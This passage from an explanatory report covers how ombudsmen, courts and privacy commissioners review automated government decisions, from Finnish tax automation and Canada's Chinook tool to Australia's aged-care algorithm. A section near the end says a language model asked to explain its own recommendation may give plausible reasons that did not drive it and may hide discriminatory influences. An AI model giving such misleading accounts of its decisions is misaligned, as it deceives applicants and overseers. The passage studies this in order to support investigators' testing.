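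He made no formal finding against the agency for failing to get legal advice in 2016, when there was less guidance for state agencies. But he warned that failing to get it today could itself be maladministration. According to the NSW Government, Revenue NSW promised to implement all his recommendations, which included smaller changes to the approval summary and better information about how to challenge an order.

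### Tax decisions without a legal basis

In Finland, the problem was a lack of legal authority. *Lagbundenhetskravet vid automatiserat beslutsfattande i myndighetsverksamhet enligt finsk rätt*, by the legal scholar Markku Suksi, describes two cases that Deputy-Ombudsman Maija Sakslin decided together on 20 November 2019. In one, the Tax Administration's records contained a contradiction about which tax a person was paying. The system sent automatic requests for an explanation, but these did not resolve the contradiction. It then billed the person for tax already paid, plus a 20% surcharge and a late-payment charge. The Tax Administration cancelled the bill after the taxpayer asked for a correction. In the other case, the system sent baseless letters to 11,000 farmers and other primary producers, threatening them with estimated tax bills and surcharges. The Tax Administration said that none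 of them had to pay anything as a result.

The authority had already corrected these mistakes, but Sakslin also examined whether it had a legal basis for automating the decisions at all. Each year the system sent about 300,000 reminders for missing returns and issued more than 112,000 estimated tax decisions, following preset rules without any official taking part. Finnish tax law's provisions on automation covered how the authority investigated a case but not how it decided one. The constitution requires all use of public power to have a basis in law and makes officials answerable for what they do. Sakslin concluded that the automated procedure was unlawful.

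Sakslin's test is stricter than the one in New South Wales. The lawyers there accepted that an agency could use software without express permission, as long as the process met the statute's requirements. Sakslin wanted precise legislation that set out how the authority selected cases for automation and how it would make its algorithms public. Whether an investigator can fault a statute for not mentioning computers therefore depends on the jurisdiction.

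In 2021 Finland's Chancellor of Justice, who supervises the legality of government, found that the social insurance agency Kela lacked an adequate legal basis for its automated benefit decisions. Kela agreed. The Chancellor did not suspect Kela of failing to protect its clients' rights, but the automated decisions still needed an adequate legal basis.

Finland's parliament approved a general law on automated decisions on 23 February 2023, and it took effect on 1 May, with 18 months for existing systems to adapt, according to the pension insurer Varma's *Automated decision-making*. *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), published in Finland's statute book, Finlands författningssamling, adds a chapter on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act. The law also addresses the failure to exercise discretion, because agencies can automate a decision only if it needs no individual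 assessment. The transport agency Traficom, for example, sends any case that needs such an assessment to an official and does not use machine learning for automated decisions.

Sakslin's finding came before this law but was not its only cause. Parliament's constitutional law committee had already raised similar questions, and she relied on its assessment. In a July 2022 statement from the Parliamentary Ombudsman's office (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, 2022), she noted that work on legislation had begun promptly after her decision.

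Sakslin later criticised a separate draft law for tax and customs, which she thought would let software impose penalties even where an official had discretion. The only limits would be in the authority's own instructions, and she wanted them in the statute. The government estimated that the Tax Administration would need 872 more person-years if it could not automate the decisions in the draft. Sakslin replied that saving staff costs does not justify departing from the constitution.

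### Why complaints did not reveal the faults

The faults are easy to see once the statute and the business rules are next to each other.

| | What the statute said | What the software did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian job seekers | Officials "may" cancel a payment if there is no excuse | Cancelled it whenever an officer recorded no excuse | No payment for four weeks |
| NSW fines, 2016–2019 | An order is allowed "only if satisfied" that enforcement is authorised | Issued an order for everyone on the list | An empty bank account |
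| Finnish taxes | Automation is allowed in investigating a case | Also decided the case | A bill for tax already paid |

The people affected could see only the last column. A job seeker who complained would probably have claimed a reasonable excuse, and if a reviewer found it weak, the cancellation would have looked correct. Many people with garnishee orders did not dispute their fines. Information Age quoted Paul Miller, the NSW Ombudsman, as saying of the automation, "They didn't even know about it". People with orders also had little reason to go to court, because they would still owe the fine even if they got the order overturned.

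Complaints led the NSW and Finnish offices to the right agency, and the investigators then asked about the whole system as well as the individual case. In the Australian federal case, complaints did not lead the Ombudsman to DEWR; the lawyers found the fault by accident, and DEWR reported it. The welfare council ACOSS (2025) complained to the Ombudsman in December 2024, after the cancellations had become public.

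An own-motion investigation could use outcomes to check whether officials are exercising a discretion the law gives them. Where the law provides that officials "may" impose a penalty, an investigator can ask how many people met the conditions for it but did not receive it. For the job seekers, the number should have been zero, because the system cancelled the payment every time. A zero would not prove that the system was unlawful, since officials might conceivably have considered every case and chosen the penalty each time. But it would be a good reason to ask for the record of one case in which someone had considered not imposing it.

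## Whether an official really made the decision

When an agency learns that its software cannot lawfully decide alone, the obvious fix is to have an official sign off, as Revenue NSW did with its garnishee orders. The sign-off may answer the legal objection, but it helps the debtor only if the official could have spotted a mistake and stopped the order.

### What an investigator can test

Human involvement is meaningful if the official could have decided differently and knew enough to tell whether she should. Nobody can inspect her state of mind afterwards, but an investigator can check whether:

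- she had the authority to depart from the software's output;
- she had the information and the time to judge it;
- the agency's records show officials departing from it, or at least considering it.

Formal sign-off needs only the right person's name on the decision. In the rent supplement case, the officer may have had full authority to change the refusal, but she saw only the total score and could not have noticed the mistake. An aged-care assessment tool in Australia gave assessors no way to override a result they could see was wrong. Where Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision, an investigator would need to check that the official had both the information to notice a mistake and the power to correct it before accepting that a human made the decision.

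If the records show that officers follow the software in 99% of cases, they may be rubber-stamping it, or the software may be right 99% of the time. A better check than the agreement rate is to find cases where the software was wrong and count how many the officers caught.

Philippe Dufresne, Canada's Privacy Commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that he had recommended more transparency about AI, partly to keep people in the process. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, his office also sponsored an international resolution on the human role in AI, which privacy authorities adopted in Seoul.

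### Mr D's visa

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of "Mr D". Many officials were involved, but none checked what the software had done until it had cost his family more than two months' income.

Mr D is a foreign citizen who lives in Australia with his wife and two children. He had applied for a protection visa and held a bridging visa, which let him stay while he waited. When the Department of Home Affairs refused him protection, he went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal split the family's case between two divisions and declined his request to hear the two parts together. The first division overturned the refusal and sent his application back to the department. Three months later, the second division did the same for his wife. It said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's application because the first division had already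 sent it back.

The department recorded the second decision as a finding that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, without giving the reason. That entry triggered the automatic cancellation of Mr D's bridging visa in October 2023, under a regulation meant for people who had not made a valid appeal, although he had made one and won. The software applied a fixed condition to an incomplete record, and nothing in the Ombudsman's account suggests that it used machine learning.

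Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new bridging visa. The department told Mr D to apply for one, then rejected two applications:

- It rejected the first because he supposedly had no valid visa application still awaiting a decision. This was wrong, since the tribunal had sent his protection application back for exactly that purpose.
- It rejected the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. This was true, but the department had everything it needed to see that the cancellation was unlawful and should have revoked it.

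Mr D's employer had suspended him because of the cancellation, and he and his wife both told the department they had no income. In its replies, the department said that a decision once made "cannot be reviewed" and that he should stop making new complaints about it. It granted his third application and told him it had corrected his visa status and trusted that this resolved the matter.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably, and made six recommendations.

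| Recommendation | Home Affairs' response |
|---|---|
| Apologise for the unlawful cancellation | Agreed, and promised a letter |
| Apologise for the two wrong rejections | Agreed, and admitted both errors |
| Tell Mr D how to claim compensation | Agreed to include this in the letter |
| Consider any claim quickly | Agreed |
| Review how staff record tribunal and court decisions | Agreed |
| Review why the correction took over two months, and whether automated decisions have sufficient safeguards | Agreed to review "action taken in response to the error" |

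The last response is narrower than the recommendation. A review of how staff handled the error could explain the two months without addressing whether software should cancel a visa based on one database entry. The third recommendation was necessary because the department had not told Mr D about the compensation scheme. When the Ombudsman's office asked about this, the department replied that he had not applied and that its website had information about the scheme.

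The officials who rejected the two applications had the correcting document, so more information would not have helped. They seem to have treated the cancellation as a fact about Mr D rather than as a computer's action that they could check. Staff who have full power to override an agency's software can still make this mistake if they don't recognise its output.

### The Chinook cases

In Canada, people refused visas have been asking the Federal Court to decide whether an officer or software refused them. Most of these cases concern Chinook, the immigration department's Excel-based tool. One part of the tool sorts applicants' information, such as age and marital status, into columns. Another provides ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt. Officers can still open the application itself while using Chinook.

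In the Federal Court case *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an Iranian applicant was refused a work permit to start a lift and escalator business and challenged the decision. He argued that AI had helped make it and that nobody had shown the software, Chinook, to be reliable. Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had "assembled" some of the input, although the immigration department says Chinook contains no AI. He didn't think the use of AI mattered, because the evidence was that a visa officer had made the decision, and the court's job was to ask whether that decision was reasonable and fair.

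Two months later, in the Federal Court's *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a restaurant owner argued that Chinook let officers work too fast to assess an application properly. Justice Shirzad Ahmed dismissed the case because the applicant had no evidence that the tool had made the assessment of his own application unfair. He added that Chinook is not intended to assess evidence or make decisions. Even so, an officer in a hurry could rely on its summary alone.

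Other applicants have won, but on the quality of the officer's reasons. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes two such cases from 2023. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes were mostly stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. The court said stock phrases are not automatically improper, but set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not engaged with a detailed study plan. The court did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

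The fullest evidence came in the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara wanted to study management in Canada. Her lawyers cross-examined the officer and filed a 1,105-page affidavit from Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches these tools. They argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, meaning it had kept her from deciding freely. They also estimated how little time the officer could have spent on the file, and said the court needed three kinds of Chinook material that the department had not kept.

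| Material | What it is | Why the judge did not require it |
|---|---|---|
| Working notes | Reminders an officer writes while handling a file | The final reasons replace them |
| Risk indicators | Warnings based on trends in, for example, fraud or misrepresentation | The file had none |
| Spreadsheets | The layout that combines these with the applicant's details | The main case system held everything except the working notes |

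Justice Michael Battista called the argument about fettering speculative. The time estimate rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed. He also declined to drop the legal presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. But he set aside the officer's refusal because the officer had doubted the logic of Mehrara's plans without addressing her detailed explanation.

According to Tao's affidavit, Chinook's risk indicators can come from a separate tool whose algorithms search old applications for patterns linked to outcomes such as misrepresentation. Other staff are supposed to check these patterns for bias before officers see them. So although Chinook itself may be little more than a spreadsheet, it can show the deciding officer the results of data mining. The officer in that case testified that she didn't know what Chinook's risk indicators were. This helped the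 government, because the indicators could not have influenced her, but it also suggests that she would have been poorly placed to question one.

Each day, the department deletes the material that Chinook generates. The Federal Court observed that this "may not reflect best practice", particularly where an application has risk indicators. The court had left the issue of missing spreadsheets open in *Ocran*, a 2022 case, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*. Applicants therefore have to rebut a presumption about what the officer considered without some of the evidence of what she saw, because the department has deleted it.

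Later applicants have done no better with arguments about the tool. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes two of them:

- In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman argued that her family's refusals were so similar that software must have written them. The court replied that they relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying.
- In *Pjetracaj* (2025), nothing showed that the officer had used Chinook at all. The court said that, even if he had, the applicant would need "clear evidence" that it made the decision unfair or unreasonable.

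In *Juarez Lopez v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)*, a November 2025 Federal Court case, the applicant pointed out that the officer's reasons and the note that Chinook had been used had the same time stamp. Justice Sébastien Grammond said this did not show how long the officer had spent on the application or that the officer "did not really make the decision". He upheld the refusal because the applicant's explanation of why she wanted to study fitness training was vague.

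Officers using Chinook refused both Mehrara and Juarez after questioning whether their studies made sense. Mehrara won because she had given a detailed explanation that the officer ignored. A refused applicant is therefore better off comparing the reasons with the evidence than trying to prove what the software did. The department has made this comparison easier by sending officers' decision notes with refusal letters, as IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025) announced.

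Good reasons for a decision don't prove that the officer read the file. A court reviewing a decision looks mainly at the reasons, and Justice Battista thought an officer's passing thoughts were only marginally relevant, if at all. An investigator can ask which documents the officer opened and how many files she closed that day. If the system logs neither, the investigator can sit with officers and watch them work.

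### When the score is the decision

A different approach, found in European law, is to examine how much the software's output determines the result. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA uses statistical methods to score how likely people are to repay. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

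Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. SCHUFA argued, in effect, that a score is only preparation for a decision. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan if the score is too low. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

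The judges worried that there would be a gap in protection if the bank alone were treated as making the decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't know how the scoring works. Under the ruling, such scoring is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Those safeguards must let the person obtain human intervention and challenge the decision.

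The case concerned a private agency and a bank, so it does not settle what happens when one government department produces a score and acts on it. That department can't say it has no access to the scoring method. But the court's reasoning would still help an investigator in Europe. If the rent supplement were European and officers refused nearly everyone who scored below 50, she could argue that the score was the decision, even if an officer signed the letter. The CJEU did not say what percentage of refusals would be enough. A high percentage might also mean that officers had looked carefully at each case and agreed with the score, so she would still need to check what they saw.

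### Do officials defer to software?

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether officials do whatever a computer suggests. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt it. If people trust computers too much, they should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert, but they did not in any of the experiments, the last of which used civil servants.

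In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

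These results don't show that officials question advice enough, because the experiments compared two sources of advice and participants could have trusted both too much. People may also behave differently in a short exercise than after reviewing dozens of files in a day.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in the United States where a predictive tool helped staff decide which reports to investigate. Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations needed a supervisor's approval. The study was not a controlled experiment, but it shows that officials can catch a tool's errors when they have other information and a way to act on it.

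Mr D's case suggests that the danger may be greater when a screen shows a cancelled visa than when it shows a risk score, because a visa status looks like a fact rather than an estimate that someone could dispute. Neither study tested whether officials would question such a status.

### Delay and inconsistency

The main argument against human review is that it is slow. Revenue NSW issued about 1.5 million garnishee orders in 2017–18. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 15 full-time staff, and spending 15 minutes, which is closer to a proper review, would have taken more than 200. The immigration department similarly built Chinook because it was receiving more and more applications. Two officers can also read the same study plan and reach opposite conclusions, while software with fixed rules treats identical applications the same way.

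But consistency is only valuable if the rule and the data are right. The software that cancelled Mr D's visa would presumably have cancelled the visa of anyone with the same entry on file. An agency can also measure how much its officers disagree by giving several of them the same files, then train them or clarify the policy.

Not every case needs the same review. Software could approve straightforward applications and leave possible refusals to people, much as Canada's work permit tools do. Most of the delay would then fall on cases where a mistake could do the most harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks for even less. It wants agencies to check an automated output when someone raises a serious question about it. In Mr D's case, this would have meant reading a tribunal decision that his lawyer had already sent. Instead, the department processed three applications, answered several complaints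 and went through an Ombudsman's investigation.

Checking only when someone complains can miss errors, because many people don't know that software was involved or can't afford a lawyer to find the error. An agency that relies on complaints should also check a random sample of unchallenged decisions. Even this sampling would not be enough under a law like the New South Wales Fines Act, which requires an official to be satisfied before making the order.

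## What it takes to explain a decision

Even when an official has considered a case properly, a refused applicant can be left unable to challenge the decision because nobody told him the reasons for it. Agencies use the word "explanation" for several things, some of which are little help to a refused applicant. An investigator therefore has to find out which kind of explanation the applicant received before judging whether it was good enough.

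### Four kinds of explanation

- A public description tells everyone that the agency uses a system, and what for.
- The general logic covers how the system treats all applicants, including which factors count, how much they count and where the cut-off is.
- The reasons are the facts, rules and judgements behind one person's result.
- A technical account traces how the software turned that person's data into an output. For fixed rules, it lists the rules that applied. For a predictive model, it is usually an estimate of how far each input pushed the score up or down.

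Suppose the man who was refused a rent supplement received all four. His usual income is $2,600 a month, but in March he also received $1,500 in back pay.

| Explanation | What he reads | What he can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public description | The department uses a scoring tool to help officers assess claims | Ask whether the tool scored him |
| General logic | Applicants need 50 points, and a monthly income above $3,000 costs nine | Work out that he should have scored 55, and suspect a mistake |
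| Reasons | The department counted his March income as $4,100, including a payment of $1,500, which took off nine points and left him with 46 | Show that the $1,500 was pay for earlier months |
| Technical account | Income rule, version 3: input 4,100, result –9 | Not much alone, but an investigator can check the letter against it |

Only the reasons let him contest the refusal directly. They give him a figure he can disprove with a payslip, so he can argue that the department got a fact wrong, because he did not earn $4,100 in March. They also let him argue that the rule is wrong, because back pay shouldn't count as monthly income. Winning on the fact would correct only his file, but if he wins on the rule, the department may have to reopen many others.

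The general logic gets him surprisingly close, but only because he can redo a points table by hand. If a predictive model had produced the score, he couldn't calculate it even if the department published every factor. The general logic also leaves out the data the department holds about him, which is where the mistake was.

From the technical account of a predictive model, an applicant might learn that his income lowered his score by nine points. That is a useful hint, but he still wouldn't know whether the income figure was right or whether the law let the department count it. The estimate also depends on whom he is compared with. His income might lower his score by nine points compared with the average applicant, but by four compared with other people in his town.

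The technical account is more useful to an investigator, because a refusal letter can be wrong about what the software did. An officer might blame the man's income out of habit when the tool had marked him down for a short tenancy. If the department has kept the right version of the rules, the investigator can rerun the case with an income of $2,600. If the score rises to 55, the letter gave the real reason.

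Agencies sometimes withhold explanations to stop people from gaming the system, as Canada's immigration department does with the rules of its work permit tools. That risk is a fair reason not to publish the exact triggers of a fraud check, but a much weaker reason not to tell a man which of his own payments an agency counted.

### The tool that sets home-care funding

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool shows how badly an agency can explain a system that only follows fixed rules. Older people who need help at home apply to a federal programme called Support at Home. An assessor records the person's health, mobility and circumstances. One algorithm uses this information to assign a funding classification, and another sets the person's priority category.

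The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the classification algorithm as rules-based. According to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025), the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing insists that the tool is not AI and that the Aged Care Rules 2025 outline the process. The tool affects many people. In October 2025, about 113,150 were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

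The department's May 2025 guide let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result, and the software had buttons for doing so. By the time the tool came into use that November, the department had removed this option. According to Aged Care Guide, Senate estimates hearings, where senators question officials, revealed that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates before the change and that the algorithm had never been trialled before the rollout.

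In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). By April, families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints. In June SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated* (2026) described a man who died after the system had classed him as low priority, and reported that the government had quietly begun a rapid review of the algorithm. His death alone can't show that the priority was wrong, but it does show how much harm a wrong one could do.

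### Bad answers or a bad formula

The department blamed the human assessor if the tool produced an inappropriate result. Ryan said this "missed the point". The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* more bluntly criticised the department for blaming assessors when it had forbidden them to correct the tool's mistakes.

The department could be right about some cases. If an assessor records that a woman can shower by herself when she can't, any formula will underestimate her needs. But the formula might give too little weight to something the assessor recorded correctly, and then better data entry would not help. A family that sees only the final classification can't tell which of these happened, so they don't know whether to ask for a corrected answer or challenge the formula. Proper reasons would list the assessor's answers and show how much the important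 ones counted.

The lack of an override might also damage the records. An assessor who is sure a result is wrong but can't change it has a motive to alter the answers until the right result comes out. The person might then get the right funding, but their file would contain a false account of their health.

### Would the Ombudsman look at the tool?

In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the complaints. According to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026), the office was not directly investigating the algorithm. Critics said this was like auditing a series of wrong answers without checking the formula behind them. MND Australia, which represents people with motor neurone disease, made the same objection. In its *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), chief executive Clare Sullivan called the investigation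 an important first step but said it would miss the central issue if it looked only at complaints.

People described the investigation's scope differently even at the time. A week later, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) referred to an investigation into the use of the tool itself. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners wanted human oversight, transparency and a review process that older people could use.

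An office can ask who chose a formula's weights, what evidence they used and whether they told anyone, all without medical expertise. These questions remain open to it even though there is a reasonable case for a narrow scope. The Ombudsman investigates administration, and whether a formula gives enough weight to dementia is partly a clinical question.

The report, published on 26 October 2026, did examine the tool, but only its administration. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the main findings:

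- The department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.
- Assessors had no legal authority to replace the tool's decisions, even when they judged a result clinically inappropriate.
- Public information did not adequately explain how the answers in an assessment produced a result.
- The department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission.

One of those recommendations was to give people subject to automated decisions a plain-language explanation and a way to seek review, and to make the business rules and algorithms public. The other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It seems a little harsh to blame one department for the lack of such a body, which would normally serve the whole government, but the department could have written a plain-language explanation on its own. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency,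 the tool was a "technological black box".

The investigation did not test whether the clinical results were correct or find out how often people received a wrong one. So the critics were partly right in April. They now had a finding that people couldn't check the formula, but they still didn't know whether it was any good. But the finding of unreasonable administration doesn't depend on the error rate, because people would have had no way to confirm their classifications even if every one were correct.

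### The department's defence

The department defended the tool by noting that it had run 22,000 live trials of the assessment questions in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to inform changes to the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The 22,000 trials could be consistent with the evidence at Senate estimates that nobody had trialled the algorithm, although the two seem to contradict each other. A trial of the questions can show whether assessors understand them and answer them consistently, but not whether the final formula gives a frail person enough care.

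Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* raises further doubts about accuracy. The tool combines 11 separately validated instruments, each with its own error rate, and the article argues that these errors compound, although errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Its more serious point is that no studies have measured how well the results predict which services people later use or what happens to them. It also suggests that the algorithm may systematically give less funding than experts would.

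To test this, experienced clinicians could assess a few hundred people without seeing the tool's results, and researchers could then compare their assessments with the tool's. At least two clinicians would need to assess each person, because clinicians also disagree, and the tool can hardly be expected to agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

The department's better argument is that a standard method allocates limited funding consistently and equitably. If every assessor could raise a classification, people with generous assessors would get more and others might wait longer. This is a good reason to control overrides, for example by requiring written reasons and checking how often each assessor overrides a classification, but not to keep the formula from the public. Nobody can confirm that the department treats similar cases the same way without knowing which cases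 it considers similar.

### How fixed rules can remain unexplained

On 6 October, three weeks before the report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce assessment results. Reproducing results is a good test of any published logic. If an outsider applies the rules to a completed assessment and gets a different classification, the department has left something out or the software doesn't follow the published rules.

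Even if the release passes that test, it would provide only the general logic. Few 85-year-olds would work through 11 instruments to find out why they got less help than they expected, and they would also need their own answers to do so. The release also covered only the classification, and a separate algorithm decides priority.

The department is probably right that the tool isn't AI, but that doesn't resolve the complaint. Even the developers of a large predictive model may struggle to say why one person got a particular score, whereas someone who has a set of fixed rules and the person's data can always work out the reason. If the applicant doesn't know the reason, it is because the department hasn't told them, which makes the failure harder to excuse and much easier to fix.

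### Override, review and reasons

The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that the officials who make assessment decisions could replace a result with their own when it is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the system sets classifications and priorities, and the report is due to be published and tabled in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

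A route for exceptional circumstances would help someone whose situation the tool was not designed for. It might not help if the formula undervalues a common condition, because thousands of people would have the same problem and none would be exceptional. Applicants also need to know how the tool treated them before they can argue that it should have treated them differently.

An opposition bill from Senator Anne Ruston would do more about this. As HelloCare (2026) described it in June, the bill would let assessors vary a result they judged inaccurate, require assessment notices to explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment.

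The Senate's Community Affairs committee has meanwhile been examining the whole programme. Its terms of reference, listed on Parliament of Australia's *Support at Home Program* page, include prices, financial hardship and the effects on remote areas. In November 2026 the committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and called for a review of how much older people contribute to the cost of their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

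The assessor's power to override the result has had most of the political attention, and it is the quickest way to help someone whose assessor can see that the result is wrong. But it works only if the assessor notices the mistake and is willing to act. The person being assessed has the strongest motive to find a mistake and often knows best what they can do. Giving them reasons for the decision would let them check it.

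### What the law makes agencies explain

Legal duties to explain differ mainly in which kind of explanation they require. Australia's Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish operational information, which means explaining the general logic. If this duty covers automated decisions, as the OAIC argues, the department arguably should have published the aged-care formula when it began using it, not almost a year later.

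The Act's protection against unpublished rules would rarely help here, because it covers only disadvantages that people could have avoided by knowing the rule. For example, if a woman can't climb stairs, knowing how many points the stairs are worth wouldn't change that.

The Ombudsman Act's ground on missing reasons applies only to discretionary powers, and the aged-care tool also shows how much that limit can exclude. Once the law stops assessors from changing a result, the department can say that they have no discretion to explain. The Ombudsman still found the administration unreasonable.

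The French rules that Bitar and colleagues used as a model come closer to what a refused applicant needs, because they cover the person's own case. Canada's directive also requires an individual explanation for many refusals, depending on the system's impact level. An older Australian with an equivalent right could find out whether the assessor recorded an answer incorrectly or the formula gave it too little weight.

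In Europe, the duty to explain can also depend on whether the score itself counts as the decision, as it did in the SCHUFA case.

### When a language model writes the reasons

An agency that has to write thousands of individual explanations may well use a language model to draft them. How much anyone can trust a draft depends on what made the decision it explains.

If fixed rules produced the decision, the model only has to turn a list of rules and figures into readable prose. It may still make a mistake, such as writing that the man's income was $4,100 every month. But an officer can catch this by comparing the letter with the list, and software can check the figures.

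Explaining a refusal is much harder if the model itself recommended it and someone then asks the model why. The model answers by generating more text, not by looking up a record of how it reached the recommendation, and that text may be what a competent officer would typically write about such a file. "The applicant's income exceeds the limit" could be true and relevant and still have had nothing to do with the recommendation. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal more but can leave out something that influenced the result.

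An investigator can test the stated reason by changing the file. If the reason was the man's income, she can lower it to $2,600 and run the case again. If the model still recommends refusal, income did not decide the matter, or at least not alone. She can also change a detail that was not in the stated reasons, such as his surname or suburb. If that turns a refusal into an approval, the stated reasons were incomplete, and the omission could point to discrimination. She should run each version several times, because the same model can give different answers to the same file.

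Human officials also give incomplete reasons. An officer may dislike an applicant's manner and then find a respectable ground for refusing him, and a court will mostly ask whether that ground is valid. It can still be fair to expect more of software, because an ombudsman can question the officer about what she did, and her prejudices affect only the files she handles. A department might use one model on every file, so a hidden influence on its recommendations could affect every applicant.

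An officer who signs a letter drafted by a model should treat the reasons in it as suggestions. She has to check each fact against the file and decide whether those facts justify a refusal under the law. If they do, and she can defend the refusal without referring to what the model wrote, she can give them as her own reasons.

Careful checking can ensure that the refusal letter is sound, but it can't show why the model flagged this applicant. Suppose the model flags foreign-born applicants more often, and officers then find a defect in most of the flagged files. Every letter might be accurate, while native-born applicants whose files have the same defects are approved because nobody checked them as closely. An investigator who read only the refusals would miss this, so she would have to compare them with a sample of approvals.

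## Whether personal information was used properly

A refusal can be lawful, carefully considered and well explained, and still rest on information the department had no right to use. An ombudsman may notice this, but it is a privacy commissioner's main business. The commissioner asks four questions:

- Did the public body have authority to collect the information, and to reuse it for this purpose?
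- Did it need the information, and was the intrusion proportionate to what it gained?
- Was the information accurate?
- Did it tell people what it was doing?

The second question has more legal force in some places than in others. Quebec's access statute and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation both require necessity. Canada's federal Privacy Act requires only that the information relate directly to one of the institution's programmes, but the federal commissioner looks at necessity anyway. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Vaccine mandates for entry into Canada* (2023), investigators checked the border rules against the Act and then examined necessity and proportionality. The Office's *Highlights from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's 2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026) explains both tests in discussing how departments monitor office attendance: the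 information must be "demonstrably necessary for the activity", and the operational need must outweigh the loss of privacy. Because these tests are advisory for federal departments, a department may fail them without breaking the law.

### Passing one test and failing the other

In the rent supplement example, the man received $4,100 in March, of which $1,500 was back pay. Suppose the department asked him what he had been paid that month, told him why it was asking, and recorded the answer correctly. Under its manual, all of that pay counted as income. A privacy commissioner would probably find nothing wrong, because the department collected a relevant figure openly and got it right. An ombudsman could still find it unreasonable to treat back pay as regular income.

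Now suppose he really does earn $3,400 every month, so the tool is right to take off nine points, and the officer explains the refusal properly. But the department found his income on a form he had given a public hospital to get cheaper treatment. An ombudsman who looked only at the decision would see the right result and sound reasons. The privacy commissioner would ask whether the man had consented to the department using the form or a law permitted it, and would uphold his complaint if neither was the case. He still wouldn't get the supplement, because he isn't entitled to it.

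In practice, the two roles overlap. An ombudsman who can report on action contrary to law can also report on a breach of privacy law, though she would normally talk to the privacy commissioner first.

### Ten thousand wrong quarantine notices

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people entering Canada had to submit their vaccination details through ArriveCAN, a government app. Fully vaccinated travellers did not have to quarantine. The app used fixed rules to determine who was exempt, based on criteria such as valid proof of vaccination or a medical exemption, and stored the result in a field called "quarantine_exempted".

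On 28 June 2022 the Canada Border Services Agency released version 3.0 of the ArriveCAN app. If people using Apple devices saved a half-finished form and returned to it later, the app skipped a calculation and left the field for its result at the default value, "false". About 10,200 travellers then received messages telling them to quarantine or risk a fine of up to $5,000. The app also sent the incorrect result to the Public Health Agency, whose staff could phone people to check that they were complying.

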